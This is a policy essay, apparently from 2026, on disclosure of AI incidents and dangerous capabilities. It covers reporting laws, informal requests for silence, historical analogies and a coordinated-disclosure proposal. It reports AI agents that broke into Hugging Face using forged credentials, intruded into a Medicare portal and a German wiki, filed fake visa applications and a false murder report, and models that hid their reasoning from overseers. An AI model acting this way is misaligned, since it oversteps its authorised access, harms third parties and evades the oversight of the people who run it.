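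Members of Congress wanted OpenAI to disclose more. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation on 9 September and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. One visible omission is the name of a company whose service the agents used for storage, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1", possibly to protect the company. Representative Pat Ryan and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said it had refused to answer, Fortune (2026) reported.

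### The Medicare portal

By 26 August, OpenAI had known of another case for two weeks. In June, during an internal test, one of its agents was researching Australian medical spending. When it could not get the data it was looking for from one government agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent read non-public files, but OpenAI and the Australian government found no sign that it had read patients' records.

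Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the Australian government released in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of training and evaluation runs. On 1 September, Sam Altman met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister. They did not discuss the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian summary of Guardian Australia's reporting. Altman may not have known about it.

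At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address where the public can send security tips to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff checked the inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the flaw on 19 September, and he told the public five days later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports his complaint that "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all."

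OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to apologise to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he says the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the affected organisations. He also says staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so wrote to technical staff.

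It is reasonable to wait for facts before making a public announcement, since an early account may be wrong and could point attackers to an unfixed flaw. But that is a poor reason not to tell the system's owner. Services Australia took the portal offline on the day it confirmed the flaw, and could have done so weeks earlier if it had been told then.

Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. That is the main difference from the Hugging Face case, in which the victim noticed the attack and could tell the public itself. Until 10 September, OpenAI alone decided whether anyone in Australia would find out.

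OpenAI says it has changed its practice. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* quotes Kwon's promise to notify those affected "even if we don't fully understand the situation", and reports that OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

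A developer can tell an organisation about an incident without telling the public. In late September OpenAI announced that it had contacted dozens of organisations, including governments and universities. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the websites OpenAI's models had visited included those of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Confirms Its AI Models Accessed US Government Websites* (2026). OpenAI confirmed to Bloomberg that its models had accessed public information on those sites.

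### Did any official ask for silence?

On 18 September, a staff member in the office of Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, saw news reports that OpenAI would soon disclose other incidents, and wondered whether the company would include the Medicare breach. Garrett McDonald, the head of information security at Services Australia, later texted the minister's office that he would "seek agreement" that OpenAI would publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement".

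The text message shows a plan to ask for an informal limit, but not whether McDonald made the request or OpenAI accepted it, although the agency held several discussions with the company the next day. Any agreement would have been in effect only briefly, because Albanese spoke within a week.

McDonald may have wanted normal coordinated disclosure, since his agency was still checking its logs and repairing code. But the minister's staff were also thinking about news coverage. A briefing from the same day rated the breach "low impact" and flagged it as sensitive because the media were covering AI security heavily. The portal had been offline for three days by then, so an announcement was more likely to embarrass the government than to expose it to attack.

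A delay alone is not evidence that officials asked for it. Australian officials could not have requested the 29-day delay before the email, because none of them yet knew about the breach. OpenAI's own explanation is enough to account for the delay, and there appears to be no report that American officials intervened. The same is true of the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases.

### The duty to report

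Most of these disclosures seem to have been voluntary under American law. CNA explained in September that no general federal law requires an AI developer to tell the public, or a regulator, about dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. But every state requires companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks, and listed companies must report cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors. A bill introduced in Congress, which its sponsor described as a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", would require reports of dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight.

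California goes further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

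The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four things:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk of one event killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or costing over $1 billion
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
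4. a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Nobody appears to have died or been injured in the OpenAI cases, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion, which leaves the fourth category. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got around OpenAI's controls, partly with forged credentials. A lawyer could argue that this was deception and that OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the agents were exploiting software, which was their task in the test. The Medicare breach fits the category even less well.

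If SB 53 had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Australia. The Act does not require a developer to notify the victim, and the public would not have seen the report. The Office of Emergency Services will publish annual summaries of anonymised, combined information from 2027.

New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that large developers would have to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027, which is too late to cover any incident in the table.

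Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The duty applies to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Fortune gives the deadlines as 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents. Those deadlines come from a code of practice that companies sign voluntarily, while Article 55 itself requires a report "without undue delay".

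These reports also go to officials first. In September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, but would not say when it received the report. Without that date, the public cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | State emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | Annual anonymised summaries from 2027 |
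| New York, RAISE Act | The state | 72 hours | Not in force until 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Nothing automatically |
| US federal law | Nobody, in general | None | Whatever the developer chooses |

Australia imposed no such duty when OpenAI sent its email. Its government is now considering one for AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and Kwon said OpenAI would support it because it would set "clear expectations".

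### An invented finding under SB 53

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how involved outside evaluators were.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that developers may redact their published safety frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The Act applies the same rule to transparency reports and also allows redactions to protect public safety. A developer that redacts either document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and must keep the full version for five years.

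In a hypothetical case, a large developer is about to release a model. In tests, the model took over the controls of a simulated water plant in 6 of 20 attempts without human help, using a flaw that real plants still have. An outside firm confirmed the result, and the developer concluded that a real attack could seriously injure more than 50 people.

| Part of the finding | What SB 53 would probably require |
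|---|---|
| The model increases the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack | The developer must include it in the summary |
| An outside firm took part in the assessment | The developer must disclose it |
| The model succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts | The developer must summarise the result, but perhaps without the score |
| The flaw and the maker of the equipment | The developer could remove them for public safety |
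| The prompts and tools that engineers used | The developer could remove them as trade secrets or for security |
| An official telephoned and asked for silence | The developer has no duty to mention the call |

The official's call would not release the developer from its duty to publish. But the Act allows redactions for national security, and a request from the White House would help the developer show that a redaction was made for that reason. The developer could then withhold more than it otherwise would, and might describe the missing material only as information removed for national security.

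A developer could also avoid a visible redaction by writing a vague summary, such as "Our tests identified elevated cyber risk," which leaves out the water plant. The Act limits this by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the developer could not write that it had found no serious danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, a small sum for companies that spend billions on computing.

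If the developer kept the model for its own use, it would not have to publish a transparency report, but it would have to send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) says that these summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. A dangerous finding about an unreleased model could therefore reach state officials without being made public.

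### Employees who speak

The public learned about some unreleased models from people who worked with them. The Axios article about models hiding their reasoning also covered a dispute inside Anthropic and OpenAI over releasing such models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some people wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and feared they would put profits first.

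Mills draws on two dozen sources, a large number for a story of this kind, and neither company denied the account in the replies that Mills quotes. Anthropic even said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. But the sources are unnamed, some work outside the companies, and the article gives no test results that outsiders could check. It also does not mention any official asking for silence. Mills does report as fact that Anthropic's mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude for his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Previously, his use of that version had only been inferred.

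SB 53 legally protects some employees who report dangers, though probably not if they go to a news outlet such as Axios. It covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people within the company. A developer cannot use a contract to forbid such a report, and an employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

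A tester who thought a developer had left a catastrophic risk out of its transparency report could tell California's attorney general, whatever the company's executives had promised the White House. This makes an informal agreement between the developer and the White House harder to keep secret from the state. The public might still not learn of the complaint, because the attorney general will publish only anonymised and combined information. If the tester went to a federal authority instead, the complaint could end up with the government that had asked for silence.

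People who change jobs also take knowledge with them. Daniel Kokotajlo and Sarah Shoker, for example, criticised the industry publicly after leaving OpenAI. Confidentiality agreements restrict what former employees can reveal, and those who own shares have a financial reason not to harm their former employer. But an executive who agrees to keep a finding quiet has to rely on every engineer who saw it to do the same, including those who later join a competitor.

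Employees can also keep a secret for a long time. OpenAI executives told staff about a security breach in April 2023 but reportedly did not tell the public or the FBI. According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023*, they kept it private because the attacker had not obtained information about customers or partners. The New York Times broke the story in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff meeting.

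## When informal limits hold and when they fail

The White House's request about British testers seems to have been short-lived. On 11 October 2026, 17 days after Politico revealed the request, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic could again give UK AISI new models before release without angering the White House. Neither the companies nor the administration immediately commented. Some earlier limits also collapsed within weeks, while others lasted years or decades.

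### The cases compared

The table compares requests for restraint with two cases in which a developer held back without any known request. It omits the order to suspend Fable 5 because that order had legal force. It also omits the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models because nobody has confirmed that an official asked for silence about them. "Reported" marks a case known mainly from unnamed sources.

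| Case | Parties | What they held back | Duration | Go-between | Gain from breaking silence | Sanction | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Notices, from 1912 | Most large British news organisations | Usually a few details | Over a century, with a wartime break | The committee's secretary | A fuller story | None from the committee; prosecution or injunction possible | Still running |
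| Fission papers, 1939 | Laboratories in four countries | All important results | Weeks | None with much standing | Credit and research money | None | Joliot's refusal |
| Fission papers, 1940–1945 | American physicists and journals | Papers that reviewers thought sensitive | About five years | Breit's committee | Credit, though Breit promised to preserve it | None | The end of the war |
| US press code, 1942–1945 | Some 13,000 newspapers and all radio stations | Many military subjects | Over three years | Byron Price, a former news editor | A scoop | Ridicule and rivals' anger; prosecution possible | The end of the war |
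| Glomar Explorer, 1975 | At least 11 news organisations | One operation | 38 days | None | A major scoop | None known | Anderson's broadcast |
| NSA wiretapping, 2004–2005 | One newspaper | A whole programme | About 13 months | None | A major scoop | None known | A reporter's forthcoming book, at least in part |
| Cryptography papers, from 1981 | A few dozen researchers | Passages, occasionally whole papers | Over a decade | An appeals committee, as proposed | One publication | Possible use of export law | Still running in 1994 |
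| Bird flu papers, 2011–2012 | Two research groups and two journals | Methods | About three months | A board of outside experts | Full publication | None for refusing, though export rules applied | The board's reversal |
| GPT-2, 2019 | One developer | The full model | Nine months | None | Wider use | None | OpenAI's decision |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | One developer and over 50 partners | General access | About two months | None | Early sales | None known | A version with more safeguards |
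| CAISI's reports, 2026 (reported) | One government office | All model assessments | Under two months for Chinese models | None | Public credit | Superiors' control over posts | Partial resumption; no new report on an American model by November |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | One developer | General access | Weeks | None | Weeks of sales | None stated | General release |
| British testers, 2026 (reported) | Two developers | Access before US tests | 17 days in public | None | British test results | None stated | Reported reversal |

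### What the lasting limits had in common

The D-Notice system, the wartime review of fission papers, the press code and the review of cryptography papers all lasted more than three years. Under each, people could find out what worried the government before they published, and they lost little by staying silent. British editors could usually run the rest of the story, and Breit promised to print withheld papers with their original dates. The press code also applied to an editor's competitors, and cryptographers could send a paper to a journal and the NSA on the same day.

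In 2026, by contrast, White House officials approached AI developers directly, and no independent person could tell a company whether a request was reasonable. That may be one reason the requests were short-lived, but the historical cases don't prove it. An arrangement that lasts for years has time to form a committee, and a world war may have helped sustain two of the four long-lived ones.

Rivals probably mattered at least as much as go-betweens. The physicists' 1939 plan collapsed after Joliot's group refused to join. A similar plan worked a year later, when most foreign rivals had stopped publishing. Colby's campaign in 1975 lasted until one broadcaster refused him.

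It is harder to see a pattern in the penalties. American physicists complied in 1940 even though they faced no penalties. The Guardian kept reporting from Snowden's documents after officials threatened legal action, though it also began to take the D-Notice secretary's advice.

The wiretapping story does not fit this pattern well. The New York Times delayed it for about 13 months, although it concerned a whole programme, nobody mediated, and the paper stood to gain a major scoop. The lack of a competitor with the story probably helped, as did the executive editor's willingness to take the officials' warnings seriously. The wartime press code also held, even though it covered thousands of outlets and whole subjects. Journalists supported the war and feared that compulsory censorship would replace the code.

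The bird flu request failed even though it involved few parties, concerned only methods, came from a board of outside experts, and left the researchers with credit for their main finding. It failed because so many scientists and health officials had a good reason to see the methods. A narrow request is therefore not enough when many people need the withheld detail and they are hard to identify.

The known cases probably also overrepresent failures, because outsiders would never hear of a limit that worked perfectly.

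### A model of repeated restraint

A repeated game is a model in which the same parties face the same choice again and again. A simple one helps explain why rivals matter so much. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

A developer has a result that officials want it to keep quiet. If it publishes, it makes a one-time gain *g* from publicity and sales but loses the officials' goodwill for good. If it keeps quiet, it receives goodwill worth *v* in every later period, perhaps as faster reviews or government contracts. The developer cares less about the future than the present, so it multiplies the value of each later period by a further factor *d*, between 0 and 1. The goodwill is then worth this much today:

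dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv/(1 − d)

Restraint is worthwhile for the developer if the gain it gives up, *g*, is at most *dv*/(1 − *d*), where *v* is the value of one period of goodwill. With *v* = 1 and *d* = 0.8, the maximum is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the developer would give up a gain worth as much as four periods of goodwill.

Suppose that a rival may end the arrangement by publishing the same result. If there is a 0.5 probability of this in each period, the developer has only a 50% chance of receiving the next period's goodwill. This lowers the effective value of *d* to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the limit to 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. A gain smaller than one period's goodwill could then be enough to make the developer publish.

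| Chance per period that a rival ends the arrangement | Effective *d* | Largest gain worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.72 | 2.57 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Even a 10% risk lowers the limit by more than a third, so officials who want silence may achieve more by bringing in one more rival than by offering each company a little more goodwill.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories acknowledged that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The petition was about the pace of development rather than disclosure, but in both cases a company that holds back alone gives its competitors an advantage.

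In the model, a developer who keeps quiet never gets *g*. A developer who only delays gives up less. If it can publish one period later and still make the full gain, that gain is worth 0.8*g* today, so it gives up only 0.2*g* by waiting. But if there is an even chance that a rival will publish first and take everything, waiting is worth 0.4*g* on average, and the developer gives up 0.6*g*. Colby's terms reduced this risk for editors, because each could publish as soon as a competitor did. OpenAI had no such protection when it delayed the general release of GPT-5.6.

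### How secrets leak

A limit can also fail even if every company wants to keep it, because someone inside leaks the secret. Suppose ten people or organisations know a secret and each has a 5% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all ten keep it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, for one year and 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, for two years.

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with more than 50 organisations. If 50 organisations held a secret and each had a 5% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of it staying secret that year would be 8%. If each had a 1% chance of leaking it, that figure would be 61%, about the same as for ten organisations at 5% each. Choosing careful partners can therefore offset the added risk of having many.

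Leaks also weaken the incentive to keep quiet. With ten holders and one-year periods, there would be a 40% chance each year that a leak would end the arrangement, even if no rival published. That would reduce the effective *d* from 0.8 to 0.48 and the largest gain worth giving up from 4 to about 0.92.

Both models leave out a great deal:

- **Motives other than gain.** Physicists in 1940 kept quiet because they feared a German bomb. An engineer may speak because silence seems wrong.
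- **Penalties.** A threat of export controls makes publishing less attractive, while liability for hiding a danger makes silence less attractive.
- **Unreliable goodwill.** Anthropic's cooperation on testing did not spare it the order over Fable.
- **Connections between holders.** Colleagues who lose trust in their executives may all start talking at once, while shared loyalty can keep thousands of people quiet.
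- **Leaks that nobody notices.** Germany and Japan seem to have made little use of what leaked from the Manhattan Project.
- **Independent discovery.** Another developer can find the same capability without any leak.

The models also don't distinguish desirable limits from undesirable ones. An agreement to hide a defect from customers could satisfy the condition for restraint just as easily as one that protects a power station.

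### How long silence can be useful

Withholding information about a dangerous capability helps most while few people can get a model that has it. Once an open-weight model has the same capability, anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough guide to how long the information is worth withholding.

In July 2026, the UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this lag using 70 short cyber tasks and simulated attacks against whole networks. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February on the short tasks. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months before GLM-5.2. That puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for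 open models released between January and September 2025.

Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3. Epoch AI also found an average lag of four months since January on its broader index of capabilities. An undated analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Open models may do better on public benchmarks because similar questions appeared in their training data. If so, the longer estimate is more accurate.

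AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open model of similar strength would appear between early August and early November. But AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made that spring. It also thought its tests probably underestimated open models slightly.

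Other closed models can catch up much faster. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had said nothing about its model's abilities, the world would probably still have learned within weeks that AI had become much better at attacking software. OpenAI could at least monitor GPT-5.5's users, which the developer of an open model cannot do.

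Silence can be useful for longer than the lag if it starts before release. AISI measured the lag by comparing release dates, but a developer may notice a capability while still training the model. If the developer tells defenders two months before release, they gain two more months.

Secrecy about an individual software flaw can stop being useful much sooner. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that, for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes into working one-click exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Publishing a fix can therefore reveal the flaw to anyone with a good open model, and keeping the bug report secret does little good after that. If flaws that Anthropic has found go unreported for several months, an open model may find them before the maintainers hear of them.

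Defenders may not be able to use a few months well. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change tactics in a week. If he is right, a hospital needs to learn of the danger almost immediately, and a government that withholds a finding for half a year uses up most of the time the hospital had to prepare.

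### Where the press analogy breaks down

Much of the evidence on informal limits comes from newspapers, but editors are in a different position from AI developers. An editor who hears about a secret submarine or wiretapping programme did not build it and cannot make it safer. An AI developer makes the hazard, sells access to it and writes the main public description of it.

Besides keeping quiet, the developer can retrain the model, add safeguards or restrict who uses it. If officials ask only for silence, the model stays as dangerous as before, and the people it could harm know less about it.

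Editors almost always lose something when they hold a story, so if they agree to an official request to hold one, they probably found the request at least somewhat persuasive. A developer loses publicity if it withholds an impressive result, but it may be glad to withhold an embarrassing one, such as evidence that a model deceives its testers. An official request would give it a respectable reason to do so, and it might agree simply because that suited it.

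Officials also depend on developers for information. The Ministry of Defence knows where its bases are when it asks editors to leave out the details, but officials often learn what a model can do from its developer, or from tests the developer allows. If reporting a capability leads to restrictions, the next developer has a reason to look less carefully or report less.

A released model's capabilities are also hard to keep secret because customers can test the model, whereas a newspaper's readers could not have found the Soviet submarine themselves.

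The law also treats newspapers and AI developers differently. American newspapers generally have no duty to print a story, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Officials have more direct power over a model than over an article. In June the Commerce Department took Fable away from its users within hours, whereas the Nixon administration failed to stop publication of the Pentagon Papers even after going to court.

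Cryptographers and virologists resemble AI developers more closely than newspapers do, because they created what they described. Xerox may be the closest comparison, since it wanted to sell encryption software and was seeking an export licence when it decided not to publish Merkle's paper. The newspaper cases are still useful for understanding how competitors react to a shared request and how hard it is to check an official's claim that publication would do harm.

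### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed an alternative to private requests in 2024. O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapted the way security researchers report software flaws. A dual-use capability is one that can serve both attack and defence, such as finding flaws in software. The proposal, which draws on interviews with 66 experts, would work in five steps:

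1. A finder discovers the capability. This could be the developer, a hired evaluator, a government tester or an independent researcher.
2. The finder reports it to a central coordinator, preferably a government office, and to the developer if someone else found it.
3. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to the agency responsible for that kind of danger.
4. The agency checks the finding and brings together defenders, who might include other agencies, AI companies or firms that make DNA to order.
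5. The defenders reduce the danger, where possible with the model's help, before the public learns of the capability.

In one of the proposal's examples, a developer discovers partway through training that a model can attack critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA confirms the result and informs the National Security Council while the developer tightens its security. Federal agencies then use the model to find flaws in several sectors so that they can be fixed. A year later, an adversary builds a similar model and achieves little with it.

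Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview in 2026, but it chose the early users itself. The example also assumes that defenders have a year, which is optimistic. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, defenders have only that long.

The scheme would give developers a standing go-between with a defined subject, which White House officials did not offer them in 2026. It would also give independent researchers a trusted channel. O'Brien and colleagues point out that finders without one may publish too early and alert attackers. Another risk is that the government acts while experts still disagree about how serious a finding is, as it did when it restricted Fable after Amazon's report. The proposal recommends an agreed scale of severity, which might have settled some of that dispute first.

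The proposal also addresses why people don't report. Companies fear that an agency will leak their trade secrets. A tester whose model produces nuclear secrets might break the law by handling the answer. Nondisclosure agreements bind many employees and evaluators. The coordinator would therefore work with other agencies and Congress on legal protections. It would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. At first, most would come from five to ten companies.

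### What exists already, and the weak points

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department began requiring some developers to report safety test results before release, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024), but the department would not say which companies the rule covered. The requirement relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. O'Brien and colleagues doubted that this was a sound basis, because the government had previously used the relevant power only for limited surveys of the defence industry. They wanted Congress to pass a new law. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order behind the requirement.

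CAISI later took on some of a coordinator's work. According to NIST, the Commerce Department made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing, and CAISI convened a taskforce of experts from several agencies. California's SB 53 also filled some of the gaps by setting reporting deadlines and protecting certain employees.

On 9 October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must report security incidents immediately. It had just learned that Claude had filed fictitious visa applications and sent police in Philadelphia a false report of a murder. According to RMF24's Polish report, *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the statement called notification "not optional" but named no penalty. Incident reports come after a model has done something wrong, whereas the clearinghouse would ideally learn about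 a capability before anyone had used it.

The proposal requires a coordinator that no party can unduly influence, which looks harder to find now than in 2024. Two of the four suggested hosts are the Commerce Department's export control bureau and the institute that became CAISI. A developer might hesitate to report a dangerous capability to the bureau that helped restrict Fable. CAISI is not a regulator, but it has reportedly come under closer White House control. It also lacks permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, so an administration can change its role without asking Congress.

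No one has clearly defined what developers would have to report. Many of the experts interviewed for the proposal thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A company afraid of punishment might overwhelm the coordinator with trivial reports, while one unsure of its legal protection might send none. The coordinator would also hold secrets that foreign spies would want, and every agency or company it told could leak them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend strong security and collecting as little information as possible, but defenders can do little with a warning that lacks details.

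Deciding when to tell the public is also difficult. A security researcher can give a software company a deadline because a fix removes most of the danger. No single company can fix a model's ability to help design a pathogen, so defenders could always ask for more time. Without a deadline, the clearinghouse might keep dangers secret indefinitely. The deadline could be based on the open-weight lag. If open models will probably match a capability in about six months, the clearinghouse could promise to describe the capability publicly by then and withhold only the details that would still help an attacker.

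The proposal covers only American companies, law and government. A Chinese developer could release an open-weight model with the same capability and report nothing. CAISI could test the model afterwards, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then anyone could have downloaded it.
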